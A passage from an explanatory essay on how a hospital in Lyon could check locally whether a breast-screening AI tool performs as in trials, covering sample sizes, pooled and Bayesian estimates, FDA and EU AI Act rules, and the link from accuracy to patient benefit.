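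Lyon can also estimate specificity without waiting to see who develops cancer later. If screening missed a cancer in two of every 1,000 women, about four of the 1,825 women counted as healthy actually have cancer, which would change the estimate by no more than about 0.2 percentage points. Missed cancers can distort sensitivity much more. If radiologists find 75 of 100 cancers at screening and the other 25 appear within two years, a tool that flags 69 of the first group and ten of the second appears to have a sensitivity of 92% at first, but only 79% once the later cancers are counted.

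The hospital will therefore notice excess recalls long before it can measure missed cancers. In London, Kelly and colleagues tightened their thresholds after about two weeks because the program was flagging too many women. If the program had missed an extra tenth of all cancers on one scanner, they would not have noticed in that time.

After one year, Lyon might find that the tool flagged 40 of its 50 cancers. The 95% interval for sensitivity would run from about 67% to 89%. A careful hospital would set a minimum acceptable sensitivity beforehand and compare the lower end of the interval with it. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) uses a one-sided version of this rule to decide when a clinical AI agent's answers can go without a clinician's review. Under that version, the lower limit for 40 out of 50 is 69%, so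 Lyon would narrowly fail to establish a sensitivity of at least 70%.

Discrimination is somewhat easier to measure because it uses every score, not just the number above a threshold. With 50 cancers and thousands of healthy women, a standard approximation gives a discrimination of 0.90 a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.06. A sample of that size is enough to detect a large drop, but not a fall from 0.90 to 0.87.

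Published validations can be just as imprecise. *External validation of predictive models for prolonged postoperative ileus following colorectal resection* tested models that predict whether the bowel will be slow to recover after surgery. The hospital had only 43 cases of slow recovery, and the estimates of discrimination and calibration had wide confidence intervals.

### Making up for too few cancers

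Ten hospitals of Lyon's size would together screen 49,000 women in about six months. If they use the same scanner model, they could pool their results, assuming the tool performs about equally well at all of them. Using the same scanner model doesn't guarantee this, since the British audit found four software versions among machines of the model that Malmö used.

An average can also hide a failure at one hospital. If sensitivity is 82% at nine hospitals and 62% at the tenth, the pooled figure is still 80%, so the hospitals should also compare their separate results. In a year, the tool would flag about 31 of 50 cancers at the tenth hospital and 41 at each of the others, a difference too large to put down to chance. A hospital with a sensitivity of 75% would be much harder to pick out.

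**Enriched case sets.** Lyon could instead collect stored images from the 250 women who had cancer over the past five years and add a random sample of 2,000 healthy women. It would need to run the tool on 2,250 examinations instead of 50,000. This method relies on the old cases resembling current ones. Images from a scanner the hospital has since replaced would be weak evidence of how the tool performs with the new one, and a set that left out cancers missed at screening would make the tool look too sensitive.

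The hospital also can't take the positive predictive value directly from such a set, because cancer is far more common in the set than among the women Lyon screens.

Lyon could also combine its own results with those from other hospitals. Suppose earlier studies found an average sensitivity of 80%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points between hospitals. In a standard Bayesian calculation, this counts the same as 63 local cancers, of which the tool flagged about 50. If the tool flagged 33 of Lyon's own 50 cancers, or 66%, the combined estimate is (50 + 33) / (63 + 50), or about 74%, with a range of roughly 66% to 82%.

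The combined range is narrower than the one from Lyon's data alone, which runs from about 52% to 78%. But it is better only if Lyon is exchangeable with the earlier hospitals, in the sense used for the colonoscopy trials. If Lyon has a new scanner on which the tool detects only 60% of cancers, including the earlier studies makes the estimate too high, and this kind of error is greatest in the hospitals that most need a local test.

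### What regulators require

Hospitals would have less to test if manufacturers had to show that a tool works on each type of scanner and in each kind of patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out what it expects of manufacturers in a 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The agency recommends that validation data represent the device's intended patients, and asks how manufacturers made sure that results generalize across clinical sites, according to MedTech Dive. A legal summary, Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, adds that validation data should come from different sites than the training data, and that manufacturers should generally analyse results by site and by the equipment that acquired the data.

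These are recommendations, and the draft says that "should" does not mean "required". The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed finishing it among its priorities for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even a manufacturer that followed every recommendation would not have to test the device at each hospital that bought it.

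If hospitals adapt models to their own patients, as Youssef and colleagues suggest, regulators have to decide which changes need a new review. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes in advance. For devices that use generative AI, the agency has issued only a discussion paper, in August 2026. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper lists "shadow deployment", another name for a silent test, among the ways to confirm performance, but does not commit the FDA to any approach.

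The European Union's AI Act will be binding. As adopted in 2024, its Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and testing data that are sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical and functional setting where people will use the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems, including hospitals, to monitor them according to the systems' instructions and, where the organizations control the input data, to make sure that these are relevant and sufficiently representative. Neither article requires a local test with a minimum number of diagnosed cases.

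The requirements do not yet apply to medical devices because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm CMS, they will apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, and to many stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. The duties for medical devices could still change, because the Commission may limit the Act's application where sector-specific law already contains similar requirements, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

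Some professional and health bodies ask for more local evidence than these rules do. WHO advises tuberculosis programmes to set thresholds using their own X-rays and laboratory results. The College of American Pathologists distinguishes a technical check on selected data from validation in real clinical use, according to *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*. That review says the test cases should reflect the site's own patients, tissue processing and scanner type.

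### From local accuracy to benefit

Suppose Lyon has completed its test and found that the tool is about as accurate as in the trial. The hospital could then argue as follows:

1. In the trial, clinicians who used a tool with this accuracy achieved a certain benefit for patients.
2. The tool has about the same accuracy in Lyon.
3. Lyon's clinicians respond to the tool as those in the trial did, and treatment after a diagnosis works as well.

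If all three premises hold, patients in Lyon should benefit about as much.

The first premise is weak because "this accuracy" does not specify which cancers the tool flags. Patients benefit when the tool flags cancers that radiologists would have missed, and two tools with the same overall sensitivity can flag very different numbers of these. Lyon should therefore compare the tool's sensitivity for missed cancers with the trial's figure, if the trial reported one. Measuring this takes even longer. If radiologists miss a quarter of cancers and the tool flags 40% of those, estimating the 40% to within ten points requires 93 missed cancers. To find that many, Lyon would need to screen about 74,000 women, which would take more than seven years.

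A tool can also seem accurate because clinicians have already recognized the problem. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns hospitals not to expect the same performance where clinicians have not yet left clues in the record. Suppose a sepsis model flags 80 of 100 patients with sepsis, but doctors had already ordered antibiotics for 60 of those 80. At most 20 patients could be treated earlier because of the flag. The German models' discrimination averaged 0.942 at discharge but only 0.831 at the end of the first day, when a warning would have been more useful. Hospitals should measure accuracy when staff can still act on the result.

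The second premise may stop being true, or become harder to check, once staff start using the tool. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop kidney injury without a warning. If doctors respond by stopping harmful drugs and prevent 20 of the injuries, the share of correct flags appears to fall from 60% to 40%, although the model is as good as before. If the hospital then retrains the model on these records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk. In breast screening, the tool can instead look better than it is, because radiologists look harder at the spots it marks and so find more of the cancers it flags than of those it misses. *From bedside to bench* also cautions that validation after deployment is difficult. A hospital could hide the tool's output for a small random share of patients, but those patients would lose any benefit from it.

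Retraining also weakens the link with the trial. A model that Lyon has adapted to its own images may be more accurate there, but it is no longer the model that the trial tested. By Nercessian and colleagues' reasoning, the trial's results are still relevant to patients for whom both versions give the same recommendation. For other patients, the hospital is assuming that a flag from the new version is as useful as a flag from the old one.

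A silent test provides no evidence for the third premise, because nobody sees the output. Lyon would have to follow it with a pilot in which radiologists use the tool. With 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the tool would flag 96 women in about nine weeks, enough to estimate to within ten percentage points how often radiologists act on a flag. But only about seven of those women would have cancer, so the hospital would learn how its radiologists respond to false alarms long before it learned how they respond to correct flags on tumours they had overlooked. It could study the second question sooner by asking them to read stored images of missed cancers with and without the tool's marks, though they might read more carefully in a test than in routine work.

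The extrapolator's circle has partly returned, since the hospital now has to examine accuracy, radiologists' responses and treatment. It has not fully returned, because Lyon can't feasibly measure the benefit directly. A new trial would need about 86,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from five to six cancers found per 1,000 women. Lyon would take 17 years to screen that many, and the trial would still only count cancers found.

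A hospital can replace the trial's accuracy figures with its own and, given time, do the same for how radiologists respond to the software. It still needs outside evidence about how finding more cancers affects patients, because a test in Lyon would not show how many of any additional cancers were worth finding early. MASAI provides some of that evidence, but not a precise estimate.
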